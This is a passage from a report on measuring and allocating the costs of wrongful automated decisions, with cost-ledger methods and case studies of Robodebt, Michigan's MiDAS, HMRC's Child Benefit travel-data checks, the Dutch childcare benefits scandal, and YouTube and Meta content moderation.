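The United States has audited denied unemployment claims in this way for years, sampling at least 150 denials of each kind per state annually. *Workers Denied* (O’Rourke, 2025) reports that 11 to 13 percent of denials in 2023 were wrong, depending on the kind. Agencies had already resolved 13 percent of the wrongful denials about past earnings, but only 2 percent of those about how the job ended. In about half of the second group, the agency had identified the issue and then taken the wrong action, so more attention from officials would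 not have been enough without better judgement.

A specimen state report in the U.S. Department of Labor's *ETA Advisory File* shows how to present the results, with one rate for all wrongful denials and another that excludes those already corrected by the agency or on appeal. A cost ledger needs both, because a person whose denial was corrected may still have gone weeks without money. The specimen's 128 audited denials gave an error rate of 11.6 percent, with an interval from 5.6 to 17.5 percent, which shows how uncertain small audits are.

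An auditor who only rereads the file will miss facts that were never recorded in it. In *Denied Claims Accuracy Pilot Project*, Woodbury and Vroman (2000) tested whether a cheaper desk review could replace fresh interviews with claimants and employers. Even after they adjusted the scoring, the desk review could flag at most 41 percent of wrongful denials on grounds other than earnings.

The auditors' independence also matters. Agarwal and colleagues warn that if the software, the appeal staff and the auditors all learned the same mistaken reading of a rule, the audit will show high accuracy and appeals will rarely succeed. Including some auditors from outside the organisation helps. Stating the standard they apply also helps, because a decision can follow the deployer's own policy and still be unlawful.

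Audits also have to cover cases in which the system did nothing, or they will not find the cases it missed. American unemployment insurance has the reverse problem. The U.S. Department of Labor bases its official improper payment rate on audits of paid claims, so the rate leaves out wrongful denials. In the five pilot states, audits of payments found that 0.6 percent of decisions about past earnings had led to payments for which the worker was wholly ineligible, while 16 percent of denials based on past earnings were wrong.

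### Price each cost

Withheld money is the easiest loss to measure, but counting the full amount at stake may overstate it. Woodbury and Vroman first cut the number of wrongful denials based on past earnings from about 131,000 to 99,000, because roughly a quarter of eligible claimants never received a first payment anyway. They then multiplied the number of wrongful denials by the weekly benefit and the weeks lost. Using two methods, they estimated the benefits lost nationwide in fiscal year 1998 at $565 million and $625 million, or just over 3 percent of the benefits paid.

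Auditors should count the hours people spend correcting a mistake and assign them a monetary value. The deployer's call logs omit time spent finding documents or queuing at an office, so auditors should ask the people in their sample about it. To value the time, *Valuing Time in U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*, a report the department commissioned, considers both what people would pay to save it and pay rates adjusted for taxes, benefits and overheads. Hours at work should be valued at the employer's total cost, while take-home pay is a common substitute for the value of a person's own hours. But if auditors use each person's own pay, a cleaner's hour counts for less than a lawyer's, and mistakes that mostly affect poor people appear less costly. Using one average rate for everyone avoids this.

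These hours can cost a lot. Jeffrey Pfeffer and colleagues (2020) estimated that the time employees spent dealing with health insurance administration cost about $21.6 billion, according to a summary by PNHP, an American physicians' group. Employees spent slightly more than half of that time at work, so employers paid for part of it. Much of the time went to ordinary paperwork, though, and only the extra hours caused by a mistake belong in a count of failures.

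Stress is harder to put in dollars. The White House's *Reducing Time Taxes and Administrative Burdens* (2023) listed stress, stigma and lost time as burdens of claiming public benefits. Researchers have since developed one-question and three-question scales to measure how burdensome people find the process, according to *The Experience of Administrative Burdens in SNAP and Medicaid* (2025). The ledger can record such a score next to the dollar figures, since leaving stress out would count it as zero and inventing a dollar value would be little better.

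Knock-on losses are easy to count twice. If an agency wrongly stops a $600 benefit and the claimant misses a $600 rent payment as a result, she has lost $600, not $1,200. A late fee or the cost of moving after an eviction is an additional loss. When someone misses treatment, the additional losses are the harm to their health and the cost of any extra care they then need. PNHP summarises a survey in which 24.4 percent of respondents had delayed or gone without care because of an administrative task, but that does not show how much sicker they became. For a business, the loss is profit, not sales. A trader locked out of an online shop for a week who misses $2,000 of sales but saves $1,400 on stock and postage has lost $600.

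Failures create work for charities, banks, police, courts and regulators, and its cost should be calculated from the hours their staff spend on it, plus overheads. Most of these organisations do not record which automated decision sent someone to them, so a short survey of new cases may be necessary. The deployer's accounts should show its refunds, appeal hearings and rework. The wages it saved by cutting reviewers should be counted in the comparison with the old process, not in the ledger.

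### Transfers, fines and who paid in the end

When an agency wrongly keeps someone's benefit, the claimant loses what the agency gains. Economists call this a transfer. It matters a great deal to the claimant, but adding it to the total loss would be a mistake because it destroys nothing. Suppose the agency repays the $600 after two months. By then, the claimant has spent 12 hours on the problem, valued at $20 each, and paid $90 to have her electricity reconnected. A charity adviser has spent three hours helping her, valued at $30 each, and the appeal hearing has cost the agency $140.

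| | Claimant | Charity | Agency | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit stopped | −$600 | $0 | +$600 | $0 |
| Benefit repaid | +$600 | $0 | −$600 | $0 |
| Claimant's time | −$240 | $0 | $0 | −$240 |
| Reconnection | −$90 | $0 | $0 | −$90 |
| Adviser's time | $0 | −$90 | $0 | −$90 |
| Hearing | $0 | $0 | −$140 | −$140 |
| Total | −$330 | −$90 | −$140 | −$560 |

The agency bears $140 of the $560, or 25 percent. If the claimant had given up at once, she would be $690 worse off and the agency $600 better off, so the combined loss would be only the $90 reconnection charge. The total can therefore look small because nobody corrected the mistake, so the ledger has to show each party's gain or loss as well.

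A fine is also a transfer, from the deployer to the public treasury. If a regulator fined the agency $100 over this case, the agency's costs would rise to $240, or 43 percent of the total, which would stay at $560. The claimant would still be $330 out of pocket, so recording the fine as compensation would understate her loss. When the deployer is a public agency, the fine may only move money between two public budgets.

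Recording who paid in the end means tracking refunds, insurance claims, settlements and any money the deployer recovers from its vendor. People who win a ruling may still not get their money back. O'Rourke notes that workers who win an unemployment appeal are paid only for the weeks in which they kept filing claims, and that some do not realise they must keep filing after a denial. In Georgia, more than a quarter of the wrongful denials that auditors found could not be paid afterwards, probably because state rules make decisions final. Some cases take years to settle, so each ledger needs a date and should list ongoing lawsuits as unresolved.

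### Look for costs nobody recorded

Some failures never produce a decision that an auditor could identify as an error. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) describes a court case about SNAP, the American food benefit programme, in which a state's call centre was too overwhelmed to handle applications properly. The judge found that whether applicants got through was arbitrary and that denying them benefits on that basis was wrongful. An affected applicant's file may show only that no interview took place. Auditors should therefore also sample abandoned calls, incomplete applications and people who suddenly stopped claiming.

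People who help those harmed by wrongful decisions often know where to look for failures. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) held workshops on a Dutch city's welfare eligibility software with municipal staff, civil society groups and ombudsmen (officials who handle complaints against the city). Participants identified hazards that the city's public register of algorithms did not reveal, including people's inability to contest wrongful decisions. With only eight participants, the study could not show how often these problems occurred, but it produced a list of what to measure.

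Published statistics may also omit the number of people affected. American insurers must now disclose how they handle requests for advance approval, but Becker's Payer Issues' *Payers ranked by prior authorization denial rates* notes that they have to report only percentages, not the number of requests or refusals. A refusal rate of 10 percent could mean 100 people or 100,000, so the rate alone is not enough for a ledger.

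The empty ledger below lists the costs to look for. Wrongful actions and missed cases need separate ledgers, because different people usually pay for them.

| Cost | Where to find its size | Size | Who paid first | Who paid in the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money withheld or taken | Audited error rate, and what people would otherwise have received | | | |
| Time spent getting it corrected | Interviews with people in the audit sample | | | |
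| Stress and stigma | Short survey scales | | | |
| Lost housing, health or trade | Extra fees, extra treatment, lost profit | | | |
| Work for charities, banks and police | Staff hours, including overheads | | | |
| Work for courts and regulators | Staff hours, including overheads | | | |
| Deployer's refunds and rework | Deployer's accounts | | | |
| Fines and settlements | Public records, with the recipient named | | | |

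A cell with no evidence should read "unknown", because a zero would enter the total as if someone had measured it. Unknowns matter more when filling them in could change the conclusion. In the worked example about review, checking every case paid for itself once the deployer bore 31 percent of the loss. If the evidence puts the deployer's share between 5 and 20 percent, filling in the remaining cells would not change the conclusion that the deployer has no financial reason to restore review. If the range is 20 to 50 percent, it would be worth paying for more evidence.

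## Benefit fraud detection: who paid for wrongful accusations

Benefit agencies lose money to fraud and error, and comparing claimants' files with tax, wage or travel records is a cheap way to look for both. These comparisons also produce false accusations, often against people with little money to spare. Auditors, courts and public inquiries have examined several of these systems, so the costs are better documented here than in most fields.

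### How averaging creates a debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, relied on a faulty calculation. Centrelink bases many benefits on what the recipient earned in each fortnight, but Robodebt spread the year's income evenly across all 26 fortnights.

Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 in that fortnight. A woman is out of work for the first half of the year, truthfully reports no earnings and receives the full benefit. She then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. Her income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. At that average she would have been entitled to only A$50 a fortnight, so the system calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, or A$5,850 in total, although she owes nothing.

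Averaging also understates her pay in the half-year when she worked, but she claimed no benefit then, so this error does not offset the overstatement in the other half. The method is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It therefore did worst with people in intermittent work, who are especially likely to need benefits for part of a year.

Recipients then had to disprove the debt themselves. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), written for people covered by the resulting class action, describes letters that asked recipients to check, confirm or update their income. It defines the disputed debts as those based on averaged income "without evidence of the frequency or regularity with which income was earned". Recipients who still had old payslips could get the debt recalculated. For those who had lost them or never saw the letter,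 the averaged figure stood, and the government collected the money through debt collectors and by taking tax refunds.

In July 2023, a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that the law did not allow the government to base debts on averaging in this way.

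Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency made nearly the same mistake. It averaged a worker's wages over a whole quarter, so a person who lost a job halfway through could appear to have been working while claiming benefits. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers a batch of 14,454 fraud findings in which staff had played some part. The agency reversed 6,872 of them, 72 percent of those because of averaging. Averaging had therefore led to wrong findings in about a third of the batch, despite the staff involvement.

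When Michigan reviewed its automated fraud cases, it dropped the charge unless the employer supplied a week-by-week breakdown of wages, which employers were often slow to do. Australia's Robodebt scheme also lacked detailed wage records, but it held the gap against the recipient. Whether someone ended up with a false debt depended largely on who had to supply the missing records.

### Michigan with and without an investigator

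The Michigan system, MiDAS, decided fraud cases by itself from October 2013 to August 2015. According to Justia's summary of a lawsuit over the system, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the software used logic trees that led to a fraud finding if a claimant did not return a questionnaire or picked certain multiple-choice answers. Undark reports that the questionnaires went to an online mailbox that people may have had no reason to check, and that claimants had 10 days to reply. Some cases dated back to 2007, according to Government Technology, so some people had to answer questions about claims they had made years earlier.

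The error rates usually quoted for MiDAS, 93 percent without staff and 44 percent with them, come from two different reviews. The 93 percent dates from late 2016, when the agency re-examined 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965, as Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports. The 44 percent comes from the full review, which the agency finished in August 2017. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) states that the agency reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, and 44 percent of the 22,589 that the computer had started and an investigator had then handled.

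The like-for-like comparison is therefore between error rates of 85 percent and 44 percent. If the full review's computer-only group includes all the cases from 2016, the error rate for the rest of that group was about 74 percent, so the well-known figure came from an unusually bad batch.

The 41-point gap is the closest thing this field has to a test of review, but how much of it the investigators caused depends on how strong their cases were to begin with. Suppose they let every justified charge through. If 85 percent of the charges in both groups were wrong at the start, then 15 of every 100 were justified, and only about 12 of the 85 wrongful ones could remain for the error rate to fall to 44 percent. The investigators would have stopped about 86 percent of the wrongful charges. If they received stronger cases, 60 percent of them wrong, they would have stopped about 48 percent of the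 wrongful charges. If only 44 percent of their cases were wrong to begin with, they would have stopped none.

The review does not show which of these answers is right, because it counted only cases that ended in a penalty and left out any charge that an investigator dropped. The boundary between the groups also changed. In May 2017 the agency reported staff involvement in about 28,000 cases, some 5,000 more than it later counted as having gone to an investigator.

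The review also left out everyone who had appealed, and they seem to have had strong cases. According to Michigan Public (2016), Michigan's Auditor General found that only 8 percent of fraud findings were upheld on appeal and that many people had never received notice of the accusation.

In most of the reversals, the agency said, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The state therefore had reason to act in many of the 85 percent. But the software labelled these overpayments, often perhaps honest mistakes, as fraud, and people then faced fraud penalties. Telling a mistake from a lie requires some idea of what the person was thinking, and an unanswered questionnaire is very poor evidence of that.

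The reasons for reversal in the staff-assisted batch suggest that telephoning claimants and rechecking files would have caught some of the errors. In 15 percent of the reversals, the agency managed to contact the claimant and learned something new. In another 7.5 percent, the information had reached the agency after the decision, but nobody had gone back to the case.

### The check that Britain dropped

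Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), also pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Apart from a check when the child turns 16, it rarely asks parents to confirm that they still qualify, so a family that moves abroad can go on receiving money for years. HMRC decided to look for such families in the Home Office's records of air travel. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, covers the scheme from its pilot in 2024 to its troubled expansion in 2025.

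The records had known weaknesses. Airlines report who intends to fly, so a parent who cancelled a holiday could appear to have left the country. The data covered only flights, so someone who flew out and came home by ferry or train seemed never to have returned, as did a family in Northern Ireland that flew back to Dublin and drove across the border. HMRC knew that travel data alone could not establish where someone lived, so in the pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll tax records for signs of a continuing job in Britain. This removed about one match in eight before HMRC contacted anyone.

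HMRC had planned to use experienced staff for the expansion as well, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. Operations staff made that decision at a workshop, and no senior official was responsible for approving it. For people who had travelled to other European countries, HMRC also lengthened the form to 14 pages and more than 70 questions. Between August and October 2025 it opened 23,794 enquiries and stopped each family's payments immediately, without waiting for a reply.

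HMRC told the auditors that this was not automated decision-making, because employees carried out the suspensions. For this report, whether it counts as an automated decision depends on whether those employees exercised any judgment. The checks that remained at the start covered matters such as whether the claimant had died or was working abroad for the government. From what the process shows, nobody weighed the evidence about where a family lived until after its payments had stopped.

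By late July 2026, HMRC had confirmed that about 14,400 of the families were eligible and about 9,300 were not, according to a letter from its chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), to a parliamentary committee. Of the 826 families in Northern Ireland, 744 had been eligible all along.

Dropping the payroll check explains only part of this. When HMRC brought back a simplified version in late October, it cleared 5,327 families, or 22 percent of the total. The National Audit Office counts a further 8,829 whom HMRC found eligible in other ways. If HMRC had run the simplified check first, it would have opened 18,467 enquiries, and about 48 percent of those families would still have lost payments they were due. Even in the pilot, which used the full check, 39 percent of the families whose payments HMRC stopped turned out to be eligible. More than half the harm came from weak data combined with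 HMRC's decision to suspend payments before asking questions.

HMRC noticed the problem fairly quickly because people could reach it by phone. It handled 403 calls about the scheme in the week of 22 September and 3,205 in the week of 27 October. Members of Parliament and journalists were also complaining, and HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October. It apologised, let people confirm their eligibility by telephone, and trained the temporary staff to do the simplified payroll check. Michigan's agency, whose phone line often went unanswered, kept using its software to accuse people for 22 months.

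HMRC had resolved 76 percent of the eligible families' cases by mid-November and 93 percent by the end of December, and it backdated the payments. It could not tell the auditors how long the average family had waited.

### Officials in the Dutch scandal

Officials took part throughout the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, so it is the hardest of these cases to blame on software. Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused at least 26,000 parents of fraud and ordered many of them to repay everything they had received, often tens of thousands of euros. From 2013, it used a risk-scoring model to choose which applications its staff should examine, and foreign nationality raised the score. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that officials who received a high-scoring file got no explanation of why the score was high.

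The model therefore helps to explain whom the authority singled out, but much less why the consequences were ruinous. Officials demanded the whole benefit back over small faults, such as a missing signature or a contribution that the parents had not fully paid, and the country's highest administrative court accepted that reading of the law until October 2019. A careful reviewer who applied that reading to each file would still have sent many of those demands. One of the best-known episodes began in 2014, when a team of officials stopped the benefits of about 300 families because they suspected the childminding agency the families used.

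The Dutch parliament's inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The state promised each wronged parent at least €30,000. For 26,000 parents, that minimum comes to €780 million, and the whole compensation programme costs several billion euros. Dutch taxpayers, most of whom had no part in the mistake, are paying for it.

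### What the settlements paid

The Australian government has settled twice over Robodebt. In November 2020 it agreed to repay A$751 million and add A$112 million in interest, according to a timeline in The Conversation. Lawyers for the recipients reopened the case in 2024 because the Royal Commission had uncovered evidence they had not seen when they settled. The government agreed in September 2025 to pay a further A$475 million, and the Federal Court approved the deal on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

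Recipients will not get all of that compensation. Under the parties' proposal, set out in the Federal Court of Australia notice, a company that financed the lawsuit in return for a share of the proceeds would take A$71.25 million of it. The government would pay up to A$13.5 million more for lawyers and up to A$60 million more to run the payment scheme. The total would be up to A$548.5 million, of which A$403.55 million would reach the people with claims. On those figures, about 26% of the money would go to the lawsuit's financier, lawyers and running the scheme.

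Most of the proposed payments per person are small. People from whom the government took money on an averaged debt could choose a fixed payment of between A$750 and A$1,750. Those who want more must prove their losses, and compensation for psychiatric or physical injury is limited to A$50,000. The scheme also covers people who became ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt debt had materially contributed to that death.

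Services Australia expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start individually assessed payments in mid-2028, about 13 years after the first letters. Anyone who had not registered by May 2026 gets nothing from this round.

The government's new spending is at most about A$660 million, consisting of A$112 million in interest and up to A$548.5 million from the second settlement. The Nightly's *Robodebt scandal* and other news reports put the cost at well over A$2 billion, but most of that is A$1.76 billion in debts that the government agreed to forgive. Cancelling debts that nobody owed costs the government nothing, and the A$751 million it repaid was money it should not have taken.

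### A ledger for MiDAS

Michigan's case has the fullest public record of who paid, partly because the court fight lasted so long. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes how one accusation unfolded. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested on time through its website, but in June 2015 it took his tax refund anyway. It returned the money in September 2015, after someone at the agency examined the information he had submitted and concluded that he had been eligible all along.

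Bauserman and others sued for the harm the accusations caused. For years the state's lawyers argued that the claimants had sued too late and could not seek damages from the state this way. In 2022 the court ruled, over three dissents, that people could claim money for a violation of their constitutional rights where no other adequate remedy existed. One of the three original claimants, Karl Williams, had already dropped out because he missed a six-month deadline. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced final approval of the $20 million settlement that January, and Bridge Michigan (2024) reports that about 3,200 people shared it.

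| Cost | Size | Who paid first | Who paid in the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money wrongly taken | $20.8 million | Accused claimants | Unemployment trust fund and penalty fund |
| Late fees, court costs, lost homes | Unknown | Accused claimants | The state for about 3,200 people, otherwise the claimants |
| Time and stress | Unknown | Accused claimants | The state for some of those 3,200, otherwise the claimants |
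| Lawyers, legal aid and other advocates | Unknown | Lawyers and advocacy groups | Mostly unknown |
| Appeal hearings | Backlog above 26,000 cases at its peak | Hearing offices | Taxpayers |
| Review of old cases | 62,784 cases, cost unknown | The agency | Taxpayers |
| Settlement, which repays part of the second and third rows | $20 million | The state | Taxpayers |
| Damages from individual officials | None from the two supervisors whom claimants pursued on appeal | Nobody | Nobody |
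| Payments by software contractors | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The refunds came partly from a fund that the accusations had helped to fill. *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017), published by the Small Business Association of Michigan, reports that the agency paid them from its trust fund, which employers support through taxes, and from its penalty and interest fund. The penalty fund had grown from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, though some of the growth came from justified penalties.

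Democrats in the state legislature complained that the refunds also did not cover the late fees and court costs that families had run up in the meantime. In February 2019, about 500 people had still not claimed their refunds, according to the Michigan Governor's Office's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). Refunds also could not make up for the criminal charges that the state had brought against 186 people and dropped in 2017 (Michigan Public, 2017).

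The Ford School estimates that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused, so roughly 8 percent of them shared in the settlement. If they had the same average losses as the others, the state would have borne about 8 percent of the harm beyond the money it took. The true share is probably higher, since people who had lost more had more reason to join the lawsuit. But it would have to be much higher to reach the 31 percent at which review paid for itself in the earlier worked example.

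The table gives no sum for lawyers and charities because nobody seems to have added up their hours. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) quotes an attorney who described travelling with other lawyers and advocates to in-person fraud hearings, only for the case to be dismissed when they arrived. The appeals backlog had begun to rise before MiDAS started and included cases unrelated to fraud, so the software caused only part of it.

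The people who ran the system have paid little in court. Four claimants pursued a separate federal lawsuit against agency staff and three contractors, but a judge refused to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected. In June 2023, the Sixth Circuit ruled for the two supervisors still in the case because they had not violated clearly established law (*Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, 2023). American officials generally do not have to pay damages themselves without such a violation.

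The contractors' liability was less clear. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan held that two of them, FAST and CSG, had acted as part of the state for the purposes of the claim, so they could be sued for constitutional violations. By 2022 only one such claim remained against them. The state paid about $52 million for MiDAS and later budgeted $78 million to replace it. Neither sum counts as a cost of the wrongful accusations, because Michigan would have needed some computer system anyway.

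### What the agencies can say in their defence

The agencies had real losses to prevent. HMRC estimates that fraud and error in Child Benefit cost £270 million in 2024-25, or 2 percent of payments. Michigan's agency lost billions to fraudsters during the COVID-19 pandemic. A later audit found more than $245 million in potentially improper payments to people who were dead, in prison or living in nursing homes, according to Bridge Michigan. An agency that checks too little also wrongs the people who have to fund these losses.

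The systems also caught people who should not have been paid. Michigan's review upheld 18,856 fraud findings. When Centrelink recalculated debts from better evidence, some Australians owed as much as it had first demanded, or more. Of the families HMRC investigated in its pilot, 61 percent were ineligible, compared with 50 percent in its other Child Benefit enquiries. HMRC credits the 2025 expansion with saving £60 million, and had forecast a return of about £14 for every pound spent, compared with the £3 that the British government normally expects from such work.

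HMRC also argued, reasonably, that using travel records would be less hassle for families. The alternative, it said, was to make all 6.9 million families confirm their eligibility from time to time to find the few who had left the country. Checking travel records would affect fewer than 1 percent of families.

This evidence supports using data to look for fraud, but it does little to justify removing the payroll check. Very few of the 9,300 families whom HMRC found ineligible would have passed that check, so the £60 million would have been almost as large with it in place. If the check took 15 minutes and cost £5 a case, running it on all 23,794 cases would have cost about £119,000 and spared 5,327 families a suspension, or about £22 per family spared. Almost every family whose income suddenly stops, and which then has to prove that it lives in Britain, loses more than that.

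The check could also let a few ineligible families through, for instance if someone kept a British job while living abroad. HMRC saved about £6,300 per ineligible case, so if 1 percent of the cleared families were ineligible, it would lose about £336,000, or £63 for every family the check spared. That makes the check more expensive but not unreasonable. The lost money would also go to the ineligible families, whereas no one gains from the stress and wasted time that the check prevents.

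Waiting before suspending payments would also have cost little. Families receive £27.05 a week for a first child at 2026-27 rates. If HMRC had kept paying all 9,300 ineligible families for four weeks while it asked questions, it would have paid out about £1 million, some of which it could have reclaimed. That is less than 2 percent of the savings it reported, or about £70 for each eligible family whose payments would have continued. Since March 2026, HMRC has checked payroll records first, and it now gives families a month to reply before stopping payments.

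The savings may be overstated, because HMRC ended payments to anyone who did not reply, and not replying is weak evidence that a family has moved abroad. HMRC had ruled against the family in only 8 percent of the cases it had closed by November 2025. That share rose to 41 percent by February, as slower cases closed, and has since fallen to 39 percent because some families asked HMRC to reconsider and won. The studies of unemployment claims found that most wronged people never appeal, so some eligible families probably remain among the 9,300.

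Early counts of such scandals can also be too high. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* reported that HMRC had wrongly suspended payments to more than 17,000 families, but the count fell to about 14,400 once most cases had closed.

By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, an average of about £63 each. That is 22 pence for each of the roughly 14,400 families whose payments were wrongly suspended. Handling more than 22,500 calls must have cost HMRC far more. The calls, questions in Parliament and press coverage seem to have changed its behaviour, while the compensation bill can hardly have had any effect.

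## Content moderation: who paid for wrongful bans and missed abuse

Social media platforms use software to flag posts, videos and accounts that may break their rules. Until recently they also employed many reviewers, often contractors, to check what the software flagged. In March 2020 the pandemic sent most reviewers home. The platforms published figures for the quarters before and after, so outsiders can see some of what the reviewers had been doing.

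### Spring 2020 without the reviewers

YouTube let its software remove videos by itself rather than remove only what its remaining staff could check, which would have left more harmful videos up. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company accepted lower accuracy on violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. The table combines removal figures from Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020) with appeal figures from The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*.

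| YouTube | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Uploaders appealed just under 3 percent of removals in both quarters, but their appeals succeeded twice as often in the second. The true number of mistakes was probably much higher than 161,000. YouTube says that in a normal quarter its reviewers clear "millions" of videos that the software has flagged. If they usually cleared two million, and the software removed that many such videos in the spring of 2020, there were about 12 wrongful removals for every video reinstated.

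YouTube limited the damage by putting extra staff on appeals and mostly ending strikes for videos that no person had reviewed. Strikes can lead to a creator losing a channel. By September, YouTube was bringing reviewers back. For a later quarter, Google's *Transparency Report* lists 9.1 million removals and 46,372 reinstatements, or 0.5 percent of removals.

Facebook, which also owns Instagram, had the opposite problem in some categories. The figures below come mainly from Rosen's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020) and Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020).

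| Items the company acted on | Jan to Mar 2020 | Apr to Jun 2020 | Jul to Sep 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instagram: suicide and self-injury | 1.3 million | 277,400 | 1.3 million |
| Instagram: child nudity and sexual exploitation | about 1 million | 481,000 | 1.0 million |
| Facebook: violent and graphic content | 25.4 million | 15 million | 19.2 million |
| Facebook: child nudity and sexual exploitation | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | 12.4 million |
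| Facebook: hate speech | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |

Removals of hate speech rose because the software had improved, particularly in languages other than English. For suicide and child exploitation material, however, the company relied heavily on people both to review it and to help the software find copies, according to Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*. Instagram's removals in both categories recovered within a quarter, while the company was still short of reviewers, because it gave the most sensitive material to the reviewers it had.

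These counts have weaknesses because they depend on how much people posted, which changed when people stayed home, and they do not show what share of the bad material the company found. Facebook's suicide and self-injury count had already fallen from 5 million at the end of 2019 to 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020, and reviewers did not go home until March, so something else also contributed to the drop. The Instagram figures are better evidence, since they fell and fully recovered in the two categories that depended most on human reviewers.

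Facebook also largely stopped hearing appeals. It told users they could register disagreement, but that "we likely won't review content a second time". Appeals fell to almost nothing in every category. In the same quarter, it restored, without any appeal, 533,000 posts it had removed as terrorism and 135,000 it had removed as organised hate, so its appeal figures included none of these reversals.

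YouTube had therefore put the burden mainly on uploaders whose videos had broken no rule, while Instagram had put much of it on the people whom the missing million or so removals would have protected.

### The second departure

Platforms are now replacing human reviewers permanently. In March 2026, Facebook's parent company, Meta (2026), announced that AI systems would take over much of its enforcement and that it would rely less on outside contractors. By June, large language models had replaced people for about half of review requests, and the goal for some kinds of violation was at least 90 percent by the end of the year, according to Financial Times reporting described in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026). The change could save Meta billions of dollars a year, according to another summary of the same reporting, *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (凤凰网科技, 2026).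 Employees told the Guardian that "skeleton teams" remained, some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff, in a passage quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026). TikTok also set out in 2025 to replace a moderation team of about 150 in Berlin, and it put hundreds of similar jobs in Britain at risk.

The companies have a serious case for automating moderation. Facebook and Instagram users produce hundreds of billions of items a quarter, more than any workforce could read. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, up from about 80 languages. In early tests, the systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams did, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. They also stopped 5,000 login-theft attempts a day that no team had caught. Software also acts in seconds, which matters when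 a scam or a threat is spreading.

Human reviewers watch the worst things people post, often for low pay. Harrison Dupré (2026) notes in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that critics have called Meta's long-time contractor in Africa a "sweatshop". Any assessment of human review has to include the harm to these workers, most of which automation removes.

Meta reports that its new models make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10 percent more violations, which would benefit many users if the result holds up. But these figures compare only single decisions, and the outcome for a user also depends on the appeal. Suppose human reviewers would wrongly remove 100 posts from some batch and the AI would wrongly remove 87. Suppose also that human appeals correct 80 percent of the mistakes users appeal, while AI appeals correct only 20 percent because a similar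 model tends to misread the same post in the same way. If 5 percent of wronged users appeal, about 86 errors remain under the AI process and 96 under the human one. If everyone appeals, about 70 remain under the AI process and 20 under the human one. The AI process leaves more errors once more than about 21 percent of wronged users appeal.

Few people appeal a deleted comment, but people who lose a business or 20 years of photographs usually do. On these assumptions, the switch improves decisions about posts and worsens decisions about accounts, unless people still review account appeals. Meta has said that people will keep "a key role" in those appeals. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Meta did not answer when Netzpolitik.org, a German news site, asked whether human oversight of an appeal was guaranteed.

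### One removal in ten

Meta began publishing the accuracy of its removals in 2025. According to Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*, more than 90 percent of removals on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram were correct in the third quarter. That left at least 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. Meta instead emphasised that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of all content. Both statements can be true because nearly all content is harmless and is never removed. For someone whose post was removed, the accuracy of removals is the more relevant figure, and it puts the chance that Meta was wrong at about one in ten.

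Meta also reported that its weekly mistakes had fallen by more than 90 percent since January 2025, when it decided to loosen enforcement of its less serious rules. Over the same period, the share of views that went to adult nudity rose, so some of the reduction in wrongful removals came with more missed cases. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes the mistake rate as steady in the last quarter of 2025, except for the number of false positives, which more than doubled.

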